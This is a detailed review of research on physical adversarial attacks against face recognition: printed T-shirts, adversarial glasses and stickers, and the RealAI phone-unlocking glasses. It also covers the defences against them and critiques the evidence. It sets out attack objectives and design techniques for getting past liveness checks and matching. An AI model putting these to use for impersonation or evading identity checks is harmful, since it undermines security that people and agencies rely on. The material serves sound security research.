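Ibsen and colleagues tested how well liveness checks handle a previously unseen attack. They printed 100 computer-generated faces on T-shirts, and eight people wore them in front of a camera that recorded colour and depth. At least two people wore each shirt in eight poses, which gave 1,608 images. The printed faces had no optimised pattern, so wearing the shirt is closer to holding up a photo than to an adversarial attack. A jacket can hide the shirt until the wearer reaches the camera. Border agencies had already identified the method as a possible threat.

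In every pose, three face detectors found the face printed on the wearer's shirt in more than 99% of images on average. They usually found the wearer's real face too, and a system that detects two faces may stop or call for staff. When the wearers covered their faces with their hands, the detectors found the real face in only 0.5% to 12% of images. Hiding the real face helps the impersonator in this unusual case because the detector still finds the one on the shirt.

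The researchers then cropped out the printed faces and compared them with pictures of the same artificial people. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, ArcFace matched 98.9% of the cropped faces to the exact picture printed on the shirt, and a commercial system matched 99.6%. With other pictures of the same person, the rates were 92.7% and 96.7%. A program had made these other pictures by changing the age, expression, lighting and head position in the original, so ordinary photos of a real target might be harder to match.

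The table shows how liveness checks performed on the shirts. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where APCER and BPCER are equal. The researchers trained the first three checks on HQ-WMCA, which contains no T-shirt attacks.

| Liveness check | Equal error rate | Genuine faces rejected when 5% of attacks pass |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, colour images | 25.8% | 72.3% |
| Two-stream network, colour only | 24.2% | 63.3% |
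| Two-stream network, colour and depth | 26.1% | 62.8% |
| Variation in depth across the face | 16.3% | 33.5% |
| Anomaly detector trained only on genuine faces | 21.7% | 42.7% |
| Depth variation and anomaly detector combined | 12.5% | 18.5% |

Even the best check would turn away almost one genuine user in five to stop 95% of the shirts. Its result may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the test data to scale the two scores it combines. Adding depth images did not help the two-stream network, perhaps because people stood at a different distance from the camera in its training data. A simple measure of how much the depth varied across the face worked better.

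All these checks examined only the cropped face, which doesn't show that the face is on somebody's chest. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) used the whole image instead. Its program draws a box around each person and each face, then measures the vertical gap between the top of the highest person box and the top of the lowest face box. If a person's box begins at row 40 and their face box at row 60, the gap is 20 rows. A face on a shirt might begin at row 350, which gives a gap of 310. The program flags an attack when the normalised gap is above a threshold.

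This separated all the T-shirt images from 152 genuine images of 19 people. With so few genuine images, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 2%, even if each image were an independent test. The method also assumes that only one person is in view, which is realistic at a border gate that admits one traveller at a time but not on a street.

An attacker could hold the printed face in front of their own, where its position would look normal. They could also try to hide their body from the person detector. The printed patches in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) hid people from one detector but transferred poorly to detectors with very different designs. If the program finds no person, it returns no score, which an operator could treat as a failed check. Adversarial glasses and stickers would pass this test because the wearer's face is where it should be.

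### Glasses that fool infrared cameras

Many access-control systems use near-infrared light, which people cannot see, so that they also work in the dark. Infrared images vary less with room lighting and have one brightness value per pixel instead of three colour values. Some researchers therefore expected infrared recognition to be harder to attack.

Cohen and Sharif tested this with printed glasses. Their systems compared an infrared photo of the wearer with ordinary colour photos in a gallery and returned the most similar person. For impersonation, the program maximised

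6 × s_target − 6 × s_self − 15 × average over c of max(0, s_c − s_target + 0.2)

Here s_target, s_self and s_c are the similarities to the target, the wearer and each person c in the gallery. The last term adds a penalty for each person whose score comes within 0.2 of the target's. If the target scores 0.5, a person at 0.4 adds 0.1 before averaging and a person at 0.2 adds nothing. This gives the attack a margin in case printing lowers the target's score.

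The researchers printed the patterns in grey. When they photographed a printed palette, the infrared camera recorded only values from about 40 to 180 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the program used only values in this range. Three people wore the glasses in a dark room, and the researchers took ten photos for each attack.

Across six recognition models, dodging succeeded in 98% of photos and impersonation in 78%. The impersonation figure comes from only 18 combinations of wearer, target and model. Of these, 12 worked in all ten photos and two never worked, so success depended heavily on the combination. Ordinary frames are unlikely to explain the attacks' success, because the wearers also had frames on in their unattacked infrared photos, and the models identified people correctly in 91% to 99.9% of unattacked photos.

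The attack was white-box, and the systems had no match threshold. When the researchers tried glasses designed for one LightCNN model on other versions of LightCNN, dodging succeeded in 23% to 63% of photos and impersonation in 0% to 37%. Impersonation never transferred between LightCNN and ResNeSt, a network with a different design.

Researchers have since tried to make patches for infrared systems less noticeable, as in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025). Cohen and Sharif show that an infrared camera alone does not protect the recognition network. They did not include a liveness check, so their experiment does not show whether a system that also uses infrared images to test for real skin would have accepted the wearers.

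### Does the "Ghost Attack" pass every check?

In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) claim to fool face matching, liveness checks and morph detection at the same time. They use Pepper's ghost, a 19th-century theatre illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects an image that seems to float in front of the viewer. The camera captures one person's face through the glass, with the reflection of another person's face on top. The result resembles a morph, a photo blended from two people's faces, but the blending happens before the light reaches the camera.

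The researchers tested photos of 100 people on a laptop screen instead of live people, recording 8,482 video frames through the glass. They argue that live subjects would not change their conclusions, but using a screen undermines the liveness result. At settings meant to reject 1% of genuine faces, the three liveness checks accepted 80% to 96% of the attack frames. They also accepted 90% to 95% of frames that showed the screen without a reflection, although a working liveness check should reject a face on a screen. For two of the three checks, adding the reflection lowered the acceptance rate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the illusion can fool a working liveness check.

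Matching was less successful. The table shows the share of frames each network matched to the person in the reflection, and the share it matched to a third person who was in neither picture.

| Network | Person in the reflection, false match rate 1% | Person in the reflection, false match rate 5% | Third person, false match rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| AdaFace | 5.5% | 8.4% | 0% |
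| buffalo_l | 7.3% | 9.3% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% | 6.1% | 20.4% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 6.7% | 25.3% |

The paper's headline success rate of 32.75% is for ArcFace at a false match rate of 5%. Most of those matches were to a third person, which would not help an attacker who claims a particular identity. Even the paper's 1% false match rate is far more lenient than the rate used in NIST's border-photo tests. buffalo_l had a lower overall acceptance rate than ArcFace, which Fitzsimmons and Czajka attribute to its face and landmark detection, but it matched the person in the reflection more often.

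The four morph detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the attack frames at a setting meant to reject 3% of genuine images. The researchers trained these detectors themselves because they could not obtain the public ones they had requested.

They also report the three parts separately and don't report how many frames passed all three. At a false match rate of 1%, at most 7.3% of frames could have matched the person in the reflection and passed the other checks, because 7.3% is the highest matching rate. If the three results were independent, the share would be between about 1% and 4% for buffalo_l, depending on the liveness check and morph detector.

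### What a complete attack has to achieve

For an impersonation to work at a gate with a liveness check, the same attempt x has to meet three conditions:

face score(x) ≥ detection threshold

similarity(f(aligned x), f(x_target)) ≥ τ

liveness score(x) ≥ liveness threshold

The success rate at each stage is not enough to work out how often an attack passes all three. Suppose the detector finds the face in 90% of attempts, the network matches it to the target in 50%, and the liveness check accepts it in 50%. The complete attack could then succeed in anywhere from 0% to 50% of attempts. It would never succeed if the liveness check rejected exactly the attempts that the network matched, for example because the pattern was most visible in them. An attacker with access to every stage could use all three scores to design the pattern, but a change that improves one score may make another worse.

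Someone dodging a street camera has an easier task. They succeed if the detector misses their face or if the similarity is too low for a match. A camera that searches a crowd may also have no liveness check. But they have to succeed in every frame, or at least enough of them to avoid an alert.

Few researchers have tested physical attacks on complete systems. Wang and colleagues cite 26 papers for laboratory tests but only four for tests on end-to-end systems such as phones and payment apps. In the laboratory tests, researchers typically photograph the wearer and pass the images to a model or online service.

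## How much of the laboratory success survives on real cameras and phones?

An attack that works in software often works less well once someone prints it and wears it in front of a camera. In an extreme case, the impersonation rate of Shen and colleagues' stickers on ArcFace fell from 63% in software to about 4% in print. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a physical attacker computes a pattern, manufactures the object and presents it to a camera. The pattern can lose some of its effect during manufacture and again in the camera.

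### From the printer to the recognised frame

Printing shifts a pattern's colours, and the paper affects how much. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), one team printed its face patches on photo paper to keep the colours as close as possible to the design. But glossy paper can reflect lamplight, which hides part of the pattern.

Strong light can erase a pattern even without a reflection. Suppose two neighbouring areas have brightness values of 180 and 220, and the light or the exposure time increases by half. The values would rise to 270 and 330, but the camera cannot record values above 255, so both areas turn white. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), a study of patches against object detectors, found that a printed patch became less effective when the image was overexposed. The same patch added digitally worked equally well at every brightness level,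 so a digital test would have missed the problem.

An adversarial pattern covers fewer pixels when the wearer is farther from the camera or turned away from it. At 1.7 millimetres per pixel, as in NIST's border photos, a sticker 13 centimetres wide covers about 76 pixels. At twice the distance it covers 38, and if the wearer then turns 45 degrees, about 27. Motion also blurs the pattern. Someone walking across the camera's view at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 centimetres during an exposure of 1/50 of a second, which smears every detail over about 16 pixels at the scale of the border photos.

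The camera's software then changes the image further. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, so the software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. It also adjusts the colour balance to suit the lighting and compresses the image, which discards fine detail. In their survey of ways to hide identity, Wei and colleagues report that patterns designed without accounting for this processing lose much of their success. They add that AT3D overcomes this loss by modelling the capture process, although its 3D-printed pieces succeeded for only 23 of 50 pairs on one device.

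### Modelling the printer and the camera

Zheng and colleagues tried to account for the colour changes caused by printing and photography in PadvFace, a white-box attack on ArcFace that uses a forehead sticker of 13 by 5.8 centimetres. They printed a chart of 512 colours, photographed it from 50 centimetres and trained a small neural network to predict how each colour would look in the photo. The attack program passes the pattern through this network before pasting it onto an image of a face, so it optimises the colours that the camera is likely to record.

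The colour model's predictions were typically off by about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255 on the chart and about 20 on a real sticker, where assuming perfect printing gave an error of 30. (These figures are converted from the mean squared errors in the paper.) The error may be larger on the sticker because its colours blend into their neighbours, whereas the chart has large squares of uniform colour. In a test with three wearers, the colour model lowered the similarity to the wearer's own photo by a further 0.03 to 0.07.

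PadvFace also varies the bending and position of the sticker, the wearer's expression, the head position and the lighting. Ordinary expectation over transformation gives all these conditions equal weight from the start. PadvFace begins with the easier ones. Leaving out the smoothness penalty, its objective is

minimise over the pattern and the weights: average over i of [wᵢ × Lᵢ + λ × (wᵢ²/2 − wᵢ)]

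Here Lᵢ is the loss under condition i and wᵢ is the weight of that condition, between 0 and 1. For a fixed pattern, the best weight is the one at which the derivative Lᵢ + λ × (wᵢ − 1) equals zero:

wᵢ = 1 − Lᵢ/λ

A condition in which the sticker works badly has a high loss and therefore gets a low weight. The program raises λ in three stages so that the average weight is 0.5, then 0.8, then 1. Suppose the loss is 0.6 in normal light and 0.8 in dim light. In the first stage, the weights are 0.57 for normal light and 0.43 for dim light. In the second stage, they are 0.83 and 0.77, and in the third they are equal. The evidence that this order helps is thin, because the direct comparison with equal weighting is a digital loss curve for one wearer.

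In the main physical test, ten people wore the stickers with a neutral expression in normal light. They sat still while a camera moved along a cross-shaped rail, so everyone was filmed from the same small range of angles, 5 degrees to either side and 2 degrees up or down. Without a sticker, the average similarity was 0.92 to the wearer's own photo and 0.09 to the target's. PadvFace lowered the first to 0.31 and raised the second to 0.30. The hat-sticker method of Komkov and Petiushko, which Zheng and colleagues adapted for comparison, reached 0.38 and 0.24.

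Zheng and colleagues report similarities instead of success rates because a success rate depends on the threshold. The table counts the wearers whose average similarity would have meant success at each of the two thresholds given earlier for other recent models.

| Attack | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging, hat-sticker method | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Dodging, PadvFace | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
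| Impersonation, hat-sticker method | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Impersonation, PadvFace | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The same PadvFace stickers would have a dodging success rate of either 50% or 90%. The paper doesn't report matching digital similarity scores for the ten wearers, so it doesn't show how much printing and filming weakened the attack.

Three people also tested stickers in dark, normal and bright light. Designing the stickers to account for lighting and expressions lowered the wearers' average similarity to their own photos from 0.47 to 0.39. Zheng and colleagues still describe current physical attacks as far from satisfactory, even with no attempt to make the stickers inconspicuous.

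### Changing the brightness

*On Brightness Agnostic Adversarial Examples Against Face Recognition Systems* (Singh, Momiyama and colleagues, 2021) focuses on brightness, which depends on the printer, paper, lighting and camera. At each step, their program multiplies the brightness of the whole photo, the patch and a random rectangle by different factors. The rectangle imitates uneven light. The program starts with small changes and allows larger ones as the attack improves.

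The researchers tested 100 altered photos per case and applied 100 random brightness changes to each. The table shows average digital success rates for glasses on four networks. The "unseen" columns are for glasses designed on a different network from the one attacked.

| Method | Dodging, known network | Impersonation, known network | Dodging, unseen | Impersonation, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
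| No brightness changes in the design | 53% | 38% | 21% | 13% |
| Gradually increasing changes | 68% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Brightness training clearly helped on the known networks, but did little for impersonation on unseen ones.

In their physical test, Singh and colleagues printed the altered photos at nine brightness levels and photographed the prints from various angles. Nobody wore the glasses, so the test covers printing and photography but not slipping frames or a moving head. The researchers report only that the average success rate for glasses was 39.96% better than with the basic method. If this is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 10% to 14% or from 50% to 70%. It is close to the relative gain of about 42% in digital impersonation, which suggests that the advantage survived printing. However, the reported gain doesn't show how often either attack worked. The researchers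 found no clear advantage when the system compressed or blurred the images before recognition.

### A digital and a physical test of the same patch

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* reports both digital and physical success rates for a grey forehead patch. In the physical test, ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera for 60 seconds, once indoors and once in daylight, with head movements of up to 15 degrees. The digital test included two controls, a rectangle with no optimised pattern and a piece of someone else's forehead.

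| Network and photo collection | Plain rectangle, digital | Other forehead, digital | Optimised patch, digital | Optimised patch, indoors | Optimised patch, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, LFW | 2.3% | 5.7% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 65.5% |
| ArcFace, CelebA | 2.4% | 6.0% | 69.0% | 66.6% | 71.6% |
| FaceNet, LFW | 15.9% | 68.2% | 86.4% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| FaceNet, CelebA | 23.8% | 64.3% | 86.9% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

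Against ArcFace, the patch's success rate with the LFW photo collection fell from 81% in the digital test to between 63% and 66% in the physical test. With CelebA, it hardly changed. Against FaceNet, it rose with both collections. The two tests define success differently, so these changes don't show how much printing and filming weakened the patch. The digital test counted a success when the similarity between two photos of the same person fell below a threshold. The physical test measured the share of video frames in which the software misidentified the wearer when searching the photo collection, to which the researchers had added ten photos of each participant. Blur or distance might have caused some of these errors, and the paper gives no physical rate without the patch for comparison.

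In the control tests, covering the forehead had almost no effect on ArcFace, so the digital effect there came from the optimised pattern. But on FaceNet, someone else's forehead was enough for the attack to succeed about two thirds of the time, even without the optimised pattern.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested their painted chevrons on generated images and on real faces, using the same measure for both, and the chevrons worked far less well on real faces. They conclude that simulation exaggerates the effect but generally ranks patterns and models in the right order. If so, digital tests are useful for choosing between attacks even when they predict success rates poorly.

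### Showing the pattern on a phone screen

Leonenkova and colleagues designed dodging patches to be shown on a phone screen, which avoids printing. A screen can show far more detail than the 112 by 112 pixels their surrogate models accept, so the program designs a sharp patch and replaces each small block of pixels with its median before passing the image to the models.

A commercial camera failed to identify the volunteer in 56% of trials with the better of the two patch versions. The camera's average confidence score for the presence of a face was higher than with any of the three earlier methods tested, so the patches did not work by hiding the face.

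The researchers report no digital success rate at the camera's threshold, which they may not have known. They give average similarities on another network, MobileFaceNet, where lower values are better for the attacker. These were 0.15 and 0.17 for the new patches and 0.20 to 0.30 for the three earlier methods. All five averages are below a threshold of 0.37, so the average patched image would have escaped recognition. In front of the real camera, the earlier methods succeeded in only 24% to 28% of trials. This gap shows how misleading a strong result on one open model can be, but it does not measure what was lost in filming, because the camera uses a different model and threshold.

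### RealAI and the 19 phones

The best-known test on complete devices comes from RealAI, a Chinese company with roots at Tsinghua University. In January 2021, *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) reported that the company had tested printed glasses on 20 phones. The team computed a pattern for the eye area from a photo of the target, printed it, cut it out and stuck it to a spectacle frame. The glasses unlocked all 19 Android phones within 15 minutes but failed on an iPhone 11. The Android phones came from five leading Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released in December 2020. RealAI also said it had passed the face checks of government and financial apps and opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

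The report relies on the company's own account and names no outside tester, and no independent replication appears to have been published. Later summaries add details but describe the unlocking speed differently. BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses* says the team enrolled the same face on every phone and the phones unlocked "instantly", while BestHub's *How Tsinghua Researchers Unlocked 19 Chinese Smartphones in 15 Minutes* says they unlocked in seconds. None of these accounts gives the number of attempts each phone needed or the number of people who wore the glasses.

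They also don't mention a control with an ordinary print of the target's eyes. The adversarial pattern was based on the target's eye area, and in the mask experiments by Liu and colleagues, an unaltered copy of that area often passed for the target in digital tests. The RealAI result is therefore evidence that glasses with a printed eye area could unlock many phones of that time, but it doesn't show how much the adversarial pattern contributed.

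The iPhone probably resisted because Face ID, Apple's face unlock system, measures the shape of the face with infrared light. Flat printed eyes do not change the shape of the wearer's nose, cheeks and jaw to match the owner's. An ordinary selfie camera records no depth, so a phone that relies on one has less information for detecting an attacker. But RealAI tested only one iPhone, and the reports do not confirm this explanation.

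Researchers unlocked an unconscious owner's iPhone with Face ID by putting glasses with black and white tape on the owner, according to iDrop News' *This Trick Could Let You Bypass Face ID*. The researchers said that Face ID cannot reliably measure depth behind glasses and uses a flat image of that area instead. The tape made closed eyes pass as open ones. The rest of the face still had to match the owner's, so a stranger could not unlock the phone by wearing the glasses. In their white paper *Biometric Authentication Under Threat*, Chen, Ma and Ma (2019), researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, call liveness detection the weak point of biometric authentication.

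### Other tests on complete systems

The end-to-end tests in the survey by Wang and colleagues used phones released in 2019, such as the iPhone 11, Samsung Galaxy S10 and Xiaomi Redmi K20 Pro, and apps such as the payment service Alipay. The security company IOActive (2025) tested commercial phones whose face unlock relied on a single selfie camera. After finding a method that unlocked a phone, it measured the spoof acceptance rate, a metric from Android's rules for phone makers. The metric makes phones easier to compare, but IOActive tested spoofing in general and did not repeat the RealAI experiment.

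A physical attack on a complete system can also be simple. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) held a printed photo of the target in front of a camera and lit it with a coloured smart bulb. Their program had searched for colours that would make the liveness check accept a photo. In 88% of attempts, the photo passed the liveness check, an image-quality check and the face match. This rate is not comparable with that of adversarial glasses, because the photo shows the target and the match is therefore correct. Cao and colleagues also surveyed industry professionals, who considered simple, visible attacks like this a greater threat than sophisticated, imperceptible ones.

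No one appears to have published a test of an adversarial object against a street camera or an airport gate in normal operation. The closest experiments, such as the makeup test by Guetta and colleagues, took place in corridors with cameras and software that the researchers had set up themselves. They chose the threshold, the enrolment photos and the camera positions, all of which could differ at an airport.

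### How many people were tested?

The 2016 glasses experiment had three wearers. If an attack succeeds for three out of three people, the observed rate is 100%, but the true rate could be much lower. The usual 95% confidence interval starts at the rate p for which three successes in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.29

The interval therefore runs from about 29% to 100%. With ten successes in ten people, it would start at 69%. AT3D's 23 successes in 50 pairs give an interval of about 32% to 61%.

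By the same method, 19 successes on 19 phones give an interval from 82% to 100%. If the 19 are a random sample, this interval estimates the share of similar phones that would accept the RealAI glasses. It doesn't estimate the share of people who could use such glasses, because all the phones had the same enrolled face. If only one person wore the glasses, the test covered one attacker-target pair, and one success in one pair gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%.

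Filming the same person for longer hardly helps, because successive frames are so similar. Statisticians estimate the number of independent observations with

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of observations, m is the number per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. If three people each provide 300 frames, the 900 frames carry about as much information as six independent observations when ρ is 0.5, and as much as three when ρ is 1.

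The same problem affects the camera test by Leonenkova and colleagues, in which five volunteers each did 25 trials. If the 125 trials were independent, the 56% success rate would have an interval of about 47% to 64%. At a ρ of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as ten independent trials, and the interval would be roughly 25% to 85%.

### Frames, attempts or people

The same success rate per frame can also result from very different outcomes. If an attack works in 60% of frames across ten people with 100 frames each, it may have worked in every frame for six people and in none for the other four, or in 60 scattered frames for each person.

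| What the attacker needs | Six people always succeed | Everyone succeeds in 60 frames |
|---|---|---|
| One frame that matches the target | 6 of 10 people succeed | 10 of 10 people succeed |
| No frame that matches the wearer | 6 of 10 people succeed | 0 of 10 people succeed |

The first row could describe an impersonator at a gate that opens after one match, and the second someone dodging a camera that raises an alert after one match. Many real systems fall between these extremes. Results per attempt are more useful than results per frame if the researchers state how long an attempt lasts and how many frames the system needs. Results per person show whether the attack works for most people or only a few.

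*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that frame-based success rates don't allow a fair comparison between patches, and that papers that show isolated successes hide the conditions under which a patch fails.

### Easy targets and old models

The choice of targets can inflate an impersonation rate. In the PadvFace test, the average similarity to the target ranged from 0.19 to 0.46 across the ten pairs. At a threshold of 0.37, three pairs succeeded. Reporting only those three would raise the success rate from 30% to 100%. Researchers can avoid this by drawing the pairs at random before the experiment, as Zheng and colleagues did, and reporting the failures.

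Some attackers are also easy to mistake for their targets before the attack begins. When Zheng and colleagues tried their impersonation stickers on CosFace, a network they had not used in the design, the average similarity to the target was 0.38, compared with 0.30 without a sticker. On another unseen network, it rose from 0.06 to only 0.16. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how often the same people pass for the target without the object.

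Testing on old models also makes attacks look stronger. The researchers designed the grey forehead patch on ArcFace, but it caused misidentification in 92% to 99% of video frames on FaceNet, a model from 2015, compared with 63% to 72% on ArcFace. Wang and colleagues note that physical attacks still concentrate on such classic models. Results on FaceNet are a poor basis for predicting whether the leading algorithms in NIST's tests are harder or easier to fool.

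## Which defences help, and against which attacks?

Developers can train a face recognition network on examples of attacks, or add software that finds and removes suspicious patterns. Operators can also change how people use the system, for example by asking them to take off their glasses. A defence that stops existing patterns may still fail against an adaptive attack, in which someone who knows how the defence works designs a new pattern to get past it.

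### Training on attacked photos

Training a network on photos of people wearing ordinary accessories is not enough to stop these attacks. The VGG networks that Sharif and colleagues attacked in their 2019 study had already trained on photos of people in ordinary glasses, but wearers of the optimised eyeglass frames still dodged recognition in at least 96% of video frames.

Adversarial training uses patterns designed against the network itself:

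minimise over θ: average over photos of [maximum over δ of loss(x + δ, y, θ)]

θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the correct name for photo x, and δ is any change the attacker may make. For each batch of photos, the program attacks the current network for a few steps, then adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the right names despite the attack. With seven attack steps, each training step takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

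Researchers first used this training against faint changes to the whole picture. *RobFR* compares 15 ordinary embedding networks with nine defended ones. The table shows how large a change had to be, in brightness levels out of 255, for a typical white-box attack to succeed. Accuracy is the share of unaltered LFW pairs that the network judged correctly.

| Network | Accuracy | Change needed for dodging | Change needed for impersonation |
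|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ordinary networks | 98.2–99.7% | 1.1–1.8 | 0.8–1.4 |
| JPEG compression before recognition | 99.6% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training (six versions) | 85.0–91.3% | 9.8–10.6 | 10.0–12.7 |

Adversarial training forced the attacker to make changes at least five times as large, but the trained networks misjudged between 9% and 15% of unaltered pairs, an error rate that would hardly be acceptable in a phone or border gate. JPEG compression barely reduced accuracy, but its benefit disappeared against a different attack, which minimises the average change across the picture. With JPEG compression, that attack needed a change of 0.75 for dodging, compared with 0.54 to 0.85 on the ordinary networks.

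Adversarial training made more difference than the choice of ordinary network. Larger networks tended to resist attacks better, but the more accurate training methods, such as ArcFace's, did not substantially increase resistance.

*RobFR* did not test worn objects, and a defence against changes of 10 levels may do little against a spectacle frame whose colours can change completely. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tested this in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* with white-box glasses attacks on their ten-person classifier. The most resistant network with ordinary adversarial training correctly identified fewer than 40% of people under strong attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered photos was below 70%, compared with 98.94% before the training.

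Adversarial training did work against the attack it was meant for. One version correctly identified 76% of faces with faint changes of up to eight levels, while the original network identified none. The poor result with glasses suggests that the networks were trained on the wrong kind of attack.

### Training on the worst rectangle

Glasses, stickers and patches have different shapes, but all of them let the attacker choose the colours freely within a limited area. Wu and colleagues used a rectangle to represent such objects in training:

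1. The program slides a grey rectangle over the photo, five pixels at a time, and finds the position that most increases the network's loss.
2. It fixes the rectangle there and optimises the colours inside it for 30 or 50 steps.
3. It adjusts the network so that it gives the right name despite the rectangle.

The rectangle covers about 10% of the picture. Optimising the colours at every position would be very slow, so the program chooses the position first. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist 30 positions, but this makes the trained network slightly less resistant.

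Rectangle training worked much better than ordinary adversarial training against the glasses. Wu and colleagues show the results only as curves, but Tong and colleagues describe the improvement as 80%. In another digital attack, the researchers designed a square patch to make the network return a chosen name and placed it at random positions. The table gives exact figures for how often the network still gave the correct name.

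| Training | No patch | Patch covers 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial, faint changes | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Rectangles of 70 by 70 pixels | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |

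Rectangle training did not reduce accuracy on photos without a patch. It also protected against patches somewhat larger than the training rectangles, but lost most of its effect when the patch covered a quarter of the picture. The patch attack was fairly weak because one pattern had to work on many photos and in many positions. A pattern designed for one wearer and one position could be harder to defend against.

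Tong and colleagues later retrained five closed-set classifiers in the same way and tested them against dodging attacks that used digitally added glasses, stickers and face masks. The face mask had a grid of 16 by 8 coloured cells, because fabric cannot reproduce fine detail. The mask attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five classifiers.

The retrained VGGFace classifier recognised more than 70% of people in the glasses or stickers but was very vulnerable to the masks. Retraining FaceNet cut the masks' success rate from 100% to 24% but gave considerably less protection against glasses and stickers. The size of the object alone therefore can't explain when rectangle training fails, and a developer would have to test each combination of network and object.

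A defence that fails against masks has a serious weakness because one mask pattern can work for many people. Before retraining, a single mask pattern shared by 20 people prevented recognition in 56% to 91% of cases, depending on the network. Shared glasses patterns did so in 2% to 23% of cases on four of the five networks.

### Does the protection carry over to embeddings?

The rectangle experiments all used closed-set classifiers. Developers can also apply adversarial training to embedding networks, as *RobFR* did, because these networks learn from photos labelled with names. But the protection must then also work for people who were not in the training photos.

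Training that keeps the right name in first place may not keep the score above the match threshold. Suppose a pattern lowers the wearer's similarity to their own photo from 0.70 to 0.35, and the next most similar person scores 0.20. The right name still comes first, but a verification system with a threshold of 0.37 rejects the wearer.

Tong and colleagues did not test rectangle training on embedding systems, so its good results on systems that choose from a short list of names are only weak evidence that it would protect phones or border gates.

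### A perfect detector that failed

Another option is to leave the recognition network unchanged and train a second network to flag attacks. Sharif and colleagues tested such a detector, which takes the intermediate results of the VGG network as input instead of the photo. They trained it on 20 photos each of 170 people, together with an attacked version of every photo.

On 20 new people, the detector caught every attack (100% recall) and raised no false alarms (100% precision). The researchers then trained their glasses generator to fool both the detector and the recognition network at the same time. The table shows the digital success rates.

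| Network | Dodging, no detector | Dodging, with detector | Impersonation, no detector | Impersonation, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | 100% | 100% | 88% | 90% |

The detector made no measurable difference to these success rates, although the frames became more noticeable. The two-point rise in the last row is well within the margin of error. The perfect score on new people had shown only that the detector recognised the attack it was trained on.

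A detector may still stop attackers who don't know about it or can't test their patterns on it. The researchers had full access to the detector and did not test whether patterns designed to evade another detector would also evade this one.

### Covering or repairing the patch

Once software has located a patch, it can cover the patch before recognition. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *RADAP*, use a segmenter, a network that estimates whether each pixel belongs to a patch. They designed the defence to work for both closed-set classifiers and embedding systems.

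A segmenter trained only on rectangles might miss spectacle frames, so the program generates patches with smooth, irregular outlines. It starts with random waves, weakens the high-frequency ones and combines them all into an image of soft light and dark areas. The brightest areas become the patch. The program then optimises the patch's colours for between 1 and 1,000 steps, so the training data includes both weak and strong attacks.

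A thin strip of pattern left at the edge might still affect recognition, so errors near the edge count more in training:

loss = −average over pixels of e^(β × g) × [m × log q + (1 − m) × log(1 − q)]

Here m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, q is the segmenter's estimated probability that the pixel belongs to the patch, and g measures how sharply m changes at that pixel. Away from the edge, g is 0 and the weight is 1. If β × g is 2 at the edge, a mistake there counts about 7.4 times as much as one away from the edge.

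The recognition network also has to work with part of the face covered, so Liu and colleagues trained it on photos with similar irregular areas blanked out. To counter attackers who have obtained the segmenter, they added a "split and fill" step, which changes the segmenter's first estimate of the patch before the software covers it.

Liu and colleagues report that RADAP protected against a wide range of patches significantly better than earlier methods, and that it was more accurate on unattacked photos than the undefended network. Training on partly blanked photos could explain the higher accuracy, since developers commonly use it to make networks more robust.

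Some earlier defences smooth areas with sharp colour changes or compress the whole photo, but Liu and colleagues say these fail once the attacker knows about them. A later method, Segment and Complete, also finds and removes patches but is less effective against several at once, such as the three small stickers used by Shen and colleagues.

DIFFender uses a diffusion model both to find the patch and to repair the picture. It adds noise to the photo and has the model remove it, several times. Ordinary parts of the face come out much the same each time, but the patch changes more, so the differences between the results show where it is. The model then fills that area with a plausible piece of face.

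Covering or repairing the patch should help more against impersonation than against dodging. Covering an impersonator's glasses removes the pattern that made the wearer resemble the target. A dodger's face is still partly hidden once the glasses are covered, so the attack becomes an ordinary disguise. Repairing the picture doesn't recover the missing features either, because the diffusion model has no image of the wearer's real eyebrows to work from. It generates new ones, which could make the face match the wearer even less.

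### Can a defence come with a guarantee?

Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a specified kind can change the system's answer for a particular photo.

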